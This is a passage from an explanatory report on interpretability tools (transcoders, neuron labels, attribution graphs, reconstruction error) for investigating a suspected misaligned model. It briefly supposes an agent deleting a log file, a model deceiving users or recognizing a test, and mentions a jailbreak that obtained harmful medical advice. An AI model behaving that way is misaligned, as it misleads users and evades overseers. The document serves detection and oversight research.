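Transcoders do reconstruct the MLP output more accurately, and they have features for specific word pairs such as "social security". For 1,500 such pairs, the passage that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair 76% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. A transcoder can also combine ambiguous neurons into a clearer feature. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", one active neuron also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general and a third to words that sound like "red". Some transcoder features combined these neurons and were active only on "red".

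Ameisen and colleagues found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. They then kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained one small linear map per layer to correct the output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders. The training used about 160 million tokens. For the example model, that would take roughly 20 GPU-hours at half of peak speed, compared with 23,000 for a full set of transcoders.

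Transcoders compare even less favourably on the example model because its experts contain so many neurons. Nearly all of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters belong to the experts, and each neuron has three lists of 7,168 weights, so each of the 60 mixture-of-experts layers has about 800,000 neurons. A set of transcoders with 30 million features has only about 490,000 features per layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend an expansion factor of at least 4, which they say in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. If that means four features per neuron, the example model would need about 190 million features and 150,000 GPU-hours.

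They trained transcoders for only one layer of one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. These had features for 26% of the layer's neurons, or 44% when training started from the neurons' own weights. Their main results come from ordinary models and separate transcoders for each layer, and they examined only two small cross-layer transcoders, so the evidence against transcoders at this scale is limited. But neurons need almost no training, so a team with a few weeks should first label the neurons active on its suspect transcripts, then train transcoders for the layers where the neurons are hard to interpret.

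Neuron labels need the same care as feature labels. The strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but the weaker ones were noticeably harder.

### Validating the features that matter

A conclusion about one behaviour may depend on only a few dozen features or neurons, which a team can study much more closely. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests each label against the inputs that activate the feature and against the feature's effect on the output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled 25 features. With no token limit, it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, about 430 times as many as in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, and 19 of its labels passed both tests. When it was limited to about 3 million tokens per feature, only 2 labels passed both, although the labels averaged 84% on both parts of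 the input test.

At 13.3 million tokens each, 40 features would take about 530 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what a quick label for all 30 million would need. The same effort for the whole dictionary would take 400 trillion. Six of the 25 labels still failed without a limit, so people should check the results. For each feature, they should:

- read passages from the full range of activation strengths, including some from the suspect transcripts
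- write passages that fit the label but differ from the known examples, as 42 + 33 does for the addition feature, and list every case where the subject allows it
- write down the expected effect of raising or suppressing the feature before trying it
- look for narrower features that share the same concept, and suppress them together

If this took two hours per feature, one person could cover 40 features in two weeks, and four people could cover them in half a week. This estimate doesn't include testing whether the features work together as the explanation claims.

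The quick labels are still useful as an index. A team can search them for words like "deception" or "test" to find candidate features in seconds, and validation will remove the false ones. Validation can't recover a relevant feature whose label was wrong, because the search misses it. The team should therefore also compare feature activity in the suspect transcripts with activity in normal ones, and examine the features that differ most, whatever their labels.

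## Building and reading attribution graphs

Labels describe individual features, but explaining why the model produced a particular token also requires knowing how the features affected one another. An attribution graph shows these interactions for one output token on one prompt. Software can build a graph for a short prompt in minutes, but a person needs hours to read it.

### From a prompt to a graph

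Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer through features for Texas. The prompt is about ten tokens long, and Haiku's largest CLT has an average of 235 active features per token. The full graph would therefore have about 2,350 feature nodes, counting a feature once for each token on which it is active.

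Ameisen and colleagues build such a graph as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns, the numbers it divides by when it normalizes its activations, and the active features.
2. Make a copy of the model that uses features in place of the MLP blocks, keeps the saved patterns and divisors fixed, and adds the reconstruction error back as a constant. On this prompt, the copy's output is identical to the original's.
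3. For each likely output token and each active feature, run a backward pass, which calculates how much every earlier node contributed to it.
4. Add up the contributions along all paths to find each node's influence on the output.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence.

Keeping the attention patterns and divisors fixed makes everything between two features linear. The input to the Texas feature is then a sum of separate contributions, so one can calculate how much of it came from Dallas. The graph cannot show why the model attended to "Dallas".

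Let $s$ be an earlier feature with activity $a_s$, and $t$ a feature in a later layer, on the same token or a later one. The contribution of $s$ to $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W^{dec}_{s,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W^{enc}_t$$

The backward pass starts from $W^{enc}_t$, the weights $t$ uses to read the residual stream. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ carries them back through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns to layer $\ell$ at the source's token. The calculation then takes their dot product with $W^{dec}_{s,\ell}$, the direction $s$ writes at that layer. A single backward pass from the Texas feature gives every earlier node's contribution to it.

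Most nodes affect the output through other nodes, so a direct contribution is a poor measure of importance. Ameisen and colleagues therefore take the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, and scale the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |E_{s' \to t}|}$$

The matrix $A$ holds the influence of each node on each other node in one step, $A^2$ holds the influence in two steps, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

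$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because every connection leads to a later layer, so no path can loop.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that "Austin" receives 50% of its input from a Texas feature, 30% from a feature that promotes capitals, and 20% directly from the token "Dallas". The Texas feature receives 90% of its input from "Dallas" and 10% from an error node. The influence of "Dallas" on the answer is then 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.65, more than three times its direct contribution, and the influence of the error node is 0.05. Because the method ignores signs at this stage, a node that suppresses "Austin" would rank as high as one that promotes it equally strongly. The reader has to check the signs of the connections to tell them apart.

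### Pruning

The 2,350 feature nodes for the Dallas prompt could have almost 3 million connections, far too many to read. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

"Circuit Tracing" shows the effect of the node threshold on a prompt that asks an 18-layer model to complete an acronym. The completeness score in the table measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

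| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary and chose them to keep graphs readable. For an investigation, I would read the graph at the default setting first and then restore the pruned nodes around any suspicious part, because a mechanism that contributes only a little to one token could still matter.

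Many graphs are larger than this example. Ameisen and colleagues write that a pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built graphs for Gemma 2 2B with ordinary transcoders. About 585 features remained at a threshold of 70%, and they had to lower the threshold to 40% to leave between 40 and 80.

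Ordinary transcoders tend to produce larger graphs because they repeat features from layer to layer, as in the Copenhagen example. For one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. So a developer that chooses ordinary transcoders to save training compute will spend more time reading the graphs.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint post by researchers from five organizations, advises against training a very sparse dictionary to reduce the need for pruning. In its tests on GPT-2, the best graphs of a given size came from using dictionaries with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph needed, then pruning. Building a graph also takes more compute when more features are active.

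### Computing cost on the example model

Each active feature needs its own backward pass, and each pass covers the whole prompt up to that feature. The cost therefore grows with the square of the prompt's length. A pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, half as many as in training, because the model's weights do not change. With $n$ tokens, $k$ active features per token and $P$ active parameters, the total is at most

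$$C \approx kn \times 2Pn = 2kPn^2$$

The next table applies this to the example model, with $P$ = 32.6 billion and $k$ = 235, the value for Haiku's CLT. The results are calculated rather than measured, and assume H100s running at half of peak speed. The last column limits the graph to 7,500 feature nodes.

| Prompt length | Backward passes, full graph | GPU-hours, full graph | GPU-hours, 7,500 nodes |
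|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 23,500 | 0.09 (5 minutes) | 0.03 |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.35 million | 850 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 tokens | 23.5 million | 85,000 | 27 |

A full graph for a short question takes very little compute, while one for the last token of a 100,000-token transcript would occupy 1,000 GPUs for three and a half days. Storage also becomes a problem. With 2.35 million feature nodes, the matrix $A$ has 5.5 trillion entries, or 11 TB at 2 bytes each, and inverting it would be another large computation.

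A real run should need less arithmetic than the table suggests. Each pass runs back from the feature's own token, so it covers only half of the text on average. It also skips the MLP blocks, which hold about three quarters of the example model's active parameters. But attention adds work in long texts, and the dictionary training runs described earlier ran at well below half of peak speed. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 short prompts because of the resources needed to generate them, even though their model had just 18 layers. I expect the first graphs on a new trillion-parameter model to take several times longer than the table implies.

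The team would also need software that can run backward passes. Inference servers run only forward passes, so the developer would have to adapt its training code. According to the PyPI page for one version of *circuit-tracer*, the public graph library, the largest supported model has 27 billion parameters.

#### Building only the important part

Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes, so most of the backward passes in a full graph are wasted. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes avoid them by building the graph adaptively. They begin at the output tokens, calculate their inputs, and estimate which features have the most influence. They then run backward passes from those features, update the estimates, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. In the meantime, they treat unexplored nodes as error nodes.

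The public library keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes by default. At that limit, a graph for a prompt of 10,000 tokens would take 2.7 GPU-hours on the example model instead of 850. Compute then grows in proportion to the prompt's length, because the number of passes stays the same.

The risk is that influence on a long prompt is spread thinly over many more than 7,500 nodes. Because unexplored nodes count as errors, this would lower the partial graph's scores, and the team could explore more nodes until the scores stop improving.

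Saving the connections would help when the team wants several graphs from one transcript. A feature's inputs are the same whichever later token the graph is for, so the second graph only needs passes from features whose inputs weren't calculated for the first. If the team wanted graphs for more than about 3,000 tokens of a 100,000-token transcript, calculating every connection once would take less compute than building a separate 7,500-node graph for each token without reusing any connections.

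#### More active features, or none

The full graph takes more compute to build and is harder to read with ordinary transcoders than with the CLT. If 50 features were active in each of the example model's 61 layers, every token would have 3,050 active features, 13 times as many as with the CLT. Even prompts of moderate length would then need adaptive construction.

Graphs can also be built from the model's own neurons, which need no dictionary. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the MLP blocks, too, as linear on the given prompt, so a single backward pass from the output estimates every neuron's total contribution. It keeps only neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the output and calculates the connections among them. On the example model, the first pass over 10,000 tokens would take one GPU little more than a second at half its peak speed.

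The same team reports in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with neurons and got similar results. These findings, together with those of Shabalin and Piotrowski in the previous section, make neuron graphs a sensible first step for a developer without a dictionary.

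### Reading a graph

A reader usually starts at the output token and works backwards. For each of the token's strongest inputs, the reader looks at the passages that activate it, decides what it represents, and then repeats the process with that input's own strongest inputs until the path reaches words in the prompt.

Several nodes often have the same role, so the reader groups them into what researchers call a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in a different case or context. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the reader groups the three. On another prompt, the differences between them might matter, and the reader would keep them separate.

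This makes grouping hard to automate with a fixed rule. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their directions and by their connections, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. They choose groups based on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

#### How many graphs a team can read

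The estimate given at the start, a few hours per short prompt, comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating a graph takes one to two hours.

Twenty analysts working two 40-hour weeks could read 800 graphs at two hours per graph. If they succeeded as often as Lindsey and colleagues, they would get a good explanation from about 200 of them. Few organizations have twenty people with enough practice, and explaining complicated behaviour would presumably take longer than two hours.

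An agent transcript can easily contain 100,000 tokens, and reading a separate graph for each token would take the same twenty analysts almost five years. They would need to choose the few tokens that commit the model to an action or a claim, such as the name of the tool it called or the first word of a false statement. At twenty graphs per transcript, 800 graphs would cover 40 transcripts.

Researchers already build graphs faster than they read them. Visitors to Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the public tool, had generated over 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their post. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic invited readers to look through graphs that its staff had not yet analysed.

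#### One graph is rarely enough

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace, the record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how the model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. To claim that a model deceives users by a certain mechanism, a team would need to find the same steps in graphs from many episodes.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the model's output. In Haiku, features that make the model say it cannot answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model wrongly answers a question about an unfamiliar person, it does so because the "can't answer" features are off, but an ordinary graph of that answer will not include them.

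Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing two prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented person called Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one of them. Misalignment investigators may have to make the same kind of comparison to learn why a model did *not* refuse an instruction or report a problem. They would need a similar episode in which the model behaved well, and would have to read twice as many graphs.

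### Automating the reading

Three recent methods use language models or fixed rules to do part of the reader's work.

#### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues tried the simplest approach, giving a language model descriptions of the features and asking it to group them. GPT-5 mini first labels each feature in the usual way, from five passages and the feature's effect on the output tokens. The same model then receives the prompt, the three most likely next tokens and the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, and sorts these features into named groups. It adds the remaining features in batches of 50 and finally merges or removes groups that are redundant or irrelevant.

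They compared the results with 15 graphs annotated by hand. In one test, a language model received the description of a group along with ten feature descriptions and had to pick the one that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automated groups made from the top 50 features, 67% for human groups and 22% for random ones. In the other, it had to find the five passages out of ten that activated a feature in the group. The automated and human groups both scored 82%, compared with 55% for random groups.

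The pipeline groups features by what their descriptions have in common, and the test scores groups on the same basis, so the first result does not mean that the pipeline's groups are a better interpretation of the graphs. People sometimes group features that look unrelated but do the same job on one prompt, like the "synergy" feature that Ameisen and colleagues placed with Michael Jordan.

A more demanding test used 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, on 97 of them. Two of the other three graphs contained a suitable feature that the pipeline had not grouped, and pruning had left no such feature in the third. The probability of the correct answer fell when Patel and colleagues suppressed the groups in the model and rose when they doubled the groups' activity.

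This is good evidence that the pipeline can find a simple step with an obvious name. But GPT-5 mini had the question and the likely answers, so it could easily have identified Texas as relevant without the features. An investigator trying to explain why an agent deleted a log file would not have the intermediate steps in advance, and neither would the labelling model.

The pipeline sorts the nodes without using each feature's position in the prompt, its layer, or its connections to other features, so it does not trace the computation. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers had already found. All of these tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small model.

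Annotation cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of 585. Annotating the 800 graphs that would occupy twenty people for two weeks would cost under $500, if a much larger model's graphs had no more than 585 features each.

#### Searching for graphs worth reading

At that price, a team can annotate far more graphs than people could read and use a language model to choose among them. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They used the ratings to select ten for review and found two of them interesting.

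One attribution graph was for a passage about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water, and further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, but the phrase "North Fork" may simply activate river features by association.

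The trial shows how a search could work, but people reviewed only ten of the 1,000 graphs, so it doesn't show how much the search would miss. A developer could measure this before an emergency by adding graphs from a model deliberately trained to have a flaw and counting how many of them the search selects.

#### Grouping neurons by what they do

For each neuron in a graph, Arora and colleagues calculate two profiles rather than rely on the passages that activate it most strongly. One shows how much each earlier token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each likely output token.

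They then compare neurons $i$ and $j$ on every prompt where both appear in the graph. Let $u$ be the similarity of their input profiles and $v$ the similarity of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity is the average over those prompts of

$$\frac{2uv}{u + v}$$

The score is high only if both $u$ and $v$ are high. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get a score of zero, so the clustering method tends to put them in different groups. When it formed 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within groups had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% for a standard clustering method. The researchers still had to choose the number of groups by hand.

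Language models then describe each group, and other models predict the group's profiles from the description alone. Arora and colleagues tested this using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions about state capitals, and scored human-written descriptions the same way.

| Average correlation with the true profile | Human descriptions | Automated descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens matter | 0.78 | 0.77 |
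| Which output tokens the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison may favour the automated descriptions, because the system writes several for each group and keeps the highest-scoring one. The system also did worse than humans on some groups. For the group that makes the model answer "Austin", its description of the relevant inputs scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the human description.

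Arora and colleagues report that their method also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that obtained harmful medical advice, and that they could steer the model through these groups. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. Studying one is closer to what a developer would need than studying questions about capitals. The method works from a set of related prompts rather than a single one, so an investigator would first have to collect several examples of the suspect behaviour.

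#### Probe prompts

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to new prompts written to test them. To find out what a feature in the Dallas graph represents, one might try sentences about Houston, about Texas without any city, and about the capital of another state. The feature probably represents Texas if it is active whenever Texas is involved, but not if it is active only on Dallas.

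Fixed thresholds assign each feature one of four roles based on its pattern of responses, and features with the same role and name form a group. A researcher can trace every decision to a specific threshold and correct it, which is much harder when a language model forms the groups. Birardi and Paulo then test a group by swapping it into another prompt and comparing the effect with that of a matched random set of features. This check works for any grouping method, so a team could also apply it to the output of the other two methods.

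Probe prompts should work well when investigators already have a hypothesis. If the developer suspects that the model recognized a test, the developer can write pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they contain signs of testing, and see which features respond. The probes will only separate concepts that someone thought to vary, so features representing an unexpected motive could end up in the wrong group.

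### Long agent transcripts

Patel and colleagues tested their pipeline only on short passages, and Arora and colleagues' main test was a one-sentence question. An agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer. Anthropic acknowledged in a 2025 post that even reasoning of a few thousand words would require improvements in the method and in how people interpret the results.

Features in a long text may depend on distant words. Arora and colleagues sampled neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured how much of their input came from the eight preceding tokens. This nearby text was enough to explain the neurons well only in the first three layers, which adds to the earlier concern about labels based on short passages.

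Another limitation is that standard graphs hold attention patterns fixed, while an agent constantly uses attention to look up earlier instructions and tool outputs. The research group OpenMOSS has developed graphs with additional nodes for attention, which Neuronpedia now offers, but only for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

A coarser kind of graph could help the team decide which parts of a transcript to examine. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds graphs that connect tokens rather than features. Each graph shows how strongly earlier tokens, including those in the model's own reasoning, influenced each generated token, so analysts can trace the final answer back to parts of the prompt. The graph does not show what happened inside the model, but it could identify the steps in a long transcript that most affected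 a suspicious action. Analysts could then build feature graphs for tokens in those steps.

The team could also shorten the transcript itself by removing tool outputs and earlier steps one at a time, rerunning the model after each removal, and keeping the shortest version in which the behaviour still occurs. If 2,000 tokens are enough, a full graph for the example model takes 34 GPU-hours instead of 85,000, and the analysts have far fewer nodes to sort through. But the shorter prompt might produce the same behaviour for a different reason. To check, the team could run the original transcript through the dictionary again and see whether the features that mattered in the short version were also active in the long one.

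## How much of the computation is reconstructed

An attribution graph explains an output only to the extent that the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations. Researchers measure this reconstruction in several ways, which can give very different results. Gao and colleagues got 98.2% with one measure and 10% with another for the same GPT-4 dictionary.

### Reconstruction error

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. It equals 1 minus the FVE used for NLAs. For a CLT, the activations are the outputs of the MLP blocks, and researchers average the FVU over all layers. The table collects values from Ameisen and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues, and Templeton and colleagues.

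| Tool | Model | Features | Active per token | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | Anthropic's 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| CLT | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| CLT | Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |
| SAEs, middle layer only | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | under 300 | at most 35% |

Dictionaries also exist for models closer in size to the example model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Goodfire later worked on Kimi K2 Thinking. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error when the number of active features was held constant. A CLT with 30 million features would therefore probably leave more than 21.7% unexplained on the example model, assuming that the example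 model is larger than Haiku.

The average also combines layers with very different errors. Zhuo and colleagues trained one CLT with ten active features in each of Qwen's 36 layers. Its error was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. When they let the number of active features vary by layer, the error in those five layers fell by less than two percentage points. Coverage may therefore be worst in the layers investigators most want to study, since the middle layers also tend to have the most abstract features.

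#### When one direction dominates

An SAE can explain nearly all of the variance and still miss much of what the model represents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten open models that produce a few extremely large values, often on the first token of a text. In the middle layers, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. The SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly, which made their overall scores look good.

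If the main direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

When $\text{FVU}_{\text{main}}$ is close to zero, the reported error is only $1-w$ times the error on the variance outside the main direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models tested, the error outside the main direction ranged from 12% to 33%.

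These SAEs were small, with four features per activation dimension, and larger ones should do better. The problem also affects published dictionaries to some extent. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the reported error. Normalizing the activations before training greatly reduced the problem in other dictionaries.

Delisle and Tan also removed the main direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the remaining error by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% for the other models they tested. A team that already has a dictionary can at least report the two errors separately.

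#### Two ways to take the average

In a forum post, StefanHex warned that researchers use different definitions of FVU. Some add up the errors and the variances over all tokens and then divide, as in the definition above. Others divide for each token and then average the results.

Suppose the squared error is 1 on each of two tokens, while their squared distances from the average activation are 100 and 2. Dividing the total error by the total squared distance gives 2/102, or about 2%. Calculating the ratio for each token and then averaging gives the mean of 1% and 50%, or 25.5%. A developer comparing a new dictionary with a published one should therefore use the same code to calculate the figure for each.

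### Running the model on the reconstruction

Reconstruction error treats every part of an activation alike, whether or not the model uses it. To measure the effect on the model's predictions, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original activation and let the remaining layers run. They then compare the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. One common score is

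$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. The GPT-4 dictionary, an SAE with 16 million features, scored 98.2%. But zeros ruin the model's predictions so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

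Gao and colleagues preferred to convert $L_{\text{rec}}$ into training compute by estimating how much pretraining a language model would need to reach the same loss. Their estimate was 10% of the compute used for GPT-4. For the example model, 10% would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a modest increase in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. The 10% therefore doesn't mean that the SAE captured a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The test, from 2024, replaced the activations at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the model, and used 64-token texts. Newer SAE training methods may do better.

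#### Agreement on the next token

A CLT can replace every MLP block at once, which allows a harder test. In that test, the 18-layer replacement model agreed with the original on about 50% of the prompts. Those prompts excluded easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

But the replacement model still used the original attention layers, so the 50% does not measure how well the CLT could replace the whole network. The 50% also comes from a small research model, and the CLT for Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error.

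Agreement on the top token is a coarse measure. If the probability of the top token fell from 70% to 40%, the result would still count as a match as long as no other token became more likely than it. For an investigation, the developer could instead run the replacement model on the suspect transcripts and record how much the probability of each important token changes.

### Scoring a single graph

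The measures so far are averages over many texts. An investigator also needs to know how much of a particular graph runs through features and how much comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, and Zhuo and colleagues give the formulas.

Let $t$ be the output token and $B_{tv}$ the total influence of node $v$ on it over paths of every length, as in the previous section. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node:

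$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{prompt tokens}} B_{te}$$

The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from features and prompt tokens, then

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{tv}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{tv}}$$

The sums run over the features and the output itself, which has a weight of 1.

In the hypothetical Dallas graph, "Austin" received 50% of its input from a Texas feature, 30% from a feature for capitals and 20% directly from "Dallas". An error node supplied 10% of the Texas feature's input. If another error node supplies 40% of the capitals feature's input and the word "capital" supplies the rest, error nodes account for 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.17 of the influence, so the replacement score is 0.83. The completeness score is (1 + 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60) / 1.80, or 0.91.

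The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as paths get longer. If every feature received 90% of its input from other features or tokens, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence could be traced back through five features. One of Anthropic's example graphs for the 18-layer model, built from a sentence ending in "telephone", has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, the same prompt scored 0.78 and 0.37. Ordinary transcoders lost many more of the full paths, probably because their paths have more steps.

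Zhuo and colleagues report averages over 100 prompts for four ways of training a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base. They excluded prompts whose next token was easy to predict. Per-Layer TopK uses the same number of features in every layer, while Cross-Layer BatchTopK divides one total number of features among all the layers and tokens in a training batch.

| Method | Active features | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
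|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

JumpReLU had the largest reconstruction error but the second-best graph scores. According to the paper, this is because it had more active features, and therefore more paths that avoided error nodes. A team that chooses a CLT by its replacement score could therefore get a less accurate one whose graphs take longer to read.

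High scores do not guarantee a useful graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and the graph contained direct links from the earlier "Sally" to this output. Such links contain no error nodes, so they raise both scores. But the model found the name by attending to what had followed "Aunt" before, and the graph doesn't show this step because it takes the attention patterns as given. Both scores also count every feature as explained, even if nobody knows what it represents.

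### Small errors with large effects

A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance in activations may not capture 80% of the computation. One reason is that variance is a squared quantity. If 20% of it is unexplained, the error is typically about 45% (the square root of 0.2) as long as the difference between the activation and its average.

The size of a reconstruction error is also a poor guide to its effect. A later layer can respond strongly to a direction that makes up only a small part of the activation, and not respond to a much larger one. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with equal reconstruction error but different activation functions harmed the model's predictions by different amounts, so it mattered which part of the activation each SAE missed.

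Rare features barely affect the average, however large they are when active. If a feature is active on one token in a million and makes up 5% of the activation's variance on that token, it contributes 0.000005% of the variance over the whole dataset, even if it controls whether the model obeys its instructions.

Errors also grow from layer to layer. Researchers train a CLT on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, errors from earlier layers change the inputs to later ones. These inputs differ from the training data, so the later features make larger errors. The differences between the two models grow similarly in perturbation tests.

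Attribution graphs avoid this build-up of error because their error nodes restore the original output even when the dictionary is poor. A correct output is therefore not evidence that the features explain it.

### A refusal that could not be traced

Error nodes can hide the whole mechanism, as one of Anthropic's examples shows. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and random capitals, for an Office macro that would search for passwords. Haiku recognized the request as harmful and refused.

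In the graph, refusal-related features were active at the start of the model's answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features. The model had evidently extracted enough meaning from the text to refuse, but the CLT captured almost none of that computation. This did not surprise the researchers, since the prompt was so unlike the CLT's usual training text.

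The same thing could happen with an agent's transcript that contains encoded data, unusual abbreviations or a private shorthand. A reader couldn't have predicted it from the 21.7% average error for Haiku's CLT, but can see in the graph that the important inputs come from error nodes. A team should therefore calculate the replacement and completeness scores for every graph it relies on, and the reconstruction error for each part of a transcript.

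### Whether larger dictionaries would close the gap

Reconstruction improves slowly but predictably as dictionaries grow. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and found that the unexplained variance was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowered the unexplained variance by about 11% of its previous value, while doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%.

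At that rate, halving the error from 27% would take about 76 times as many features, or roughly 90 million for this 8-billion-parameter model, and training compute would grow at least in proportion. Reaching 5% would take almost 40,000 times the current number of features. Both estimates assume the trend continues far beyond the fourfold range tested.

It may not continue. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their SAEs for GPT-4 with $n$ features, of which $k$ were active on each token:

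$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second depends only on the number of active features, so a larger dictionary cannot reduce the error below the second term. With the paper's fitted constants and 128 active features, the formula gives the following errors.

| Features | Unexplained variance |
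|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% |
| 16 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| No limit | 18% |

Doubling the number of active features to 256 would lower the floor only from 18% to 17%. These values come from a curve fitted to one family of models. The floor is an extrapolation, but including a term for it made the curve fit substantially better. Researchers have suggested several causes for such a floor, and these causes lead to different advice for a developer.

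#### Too few features

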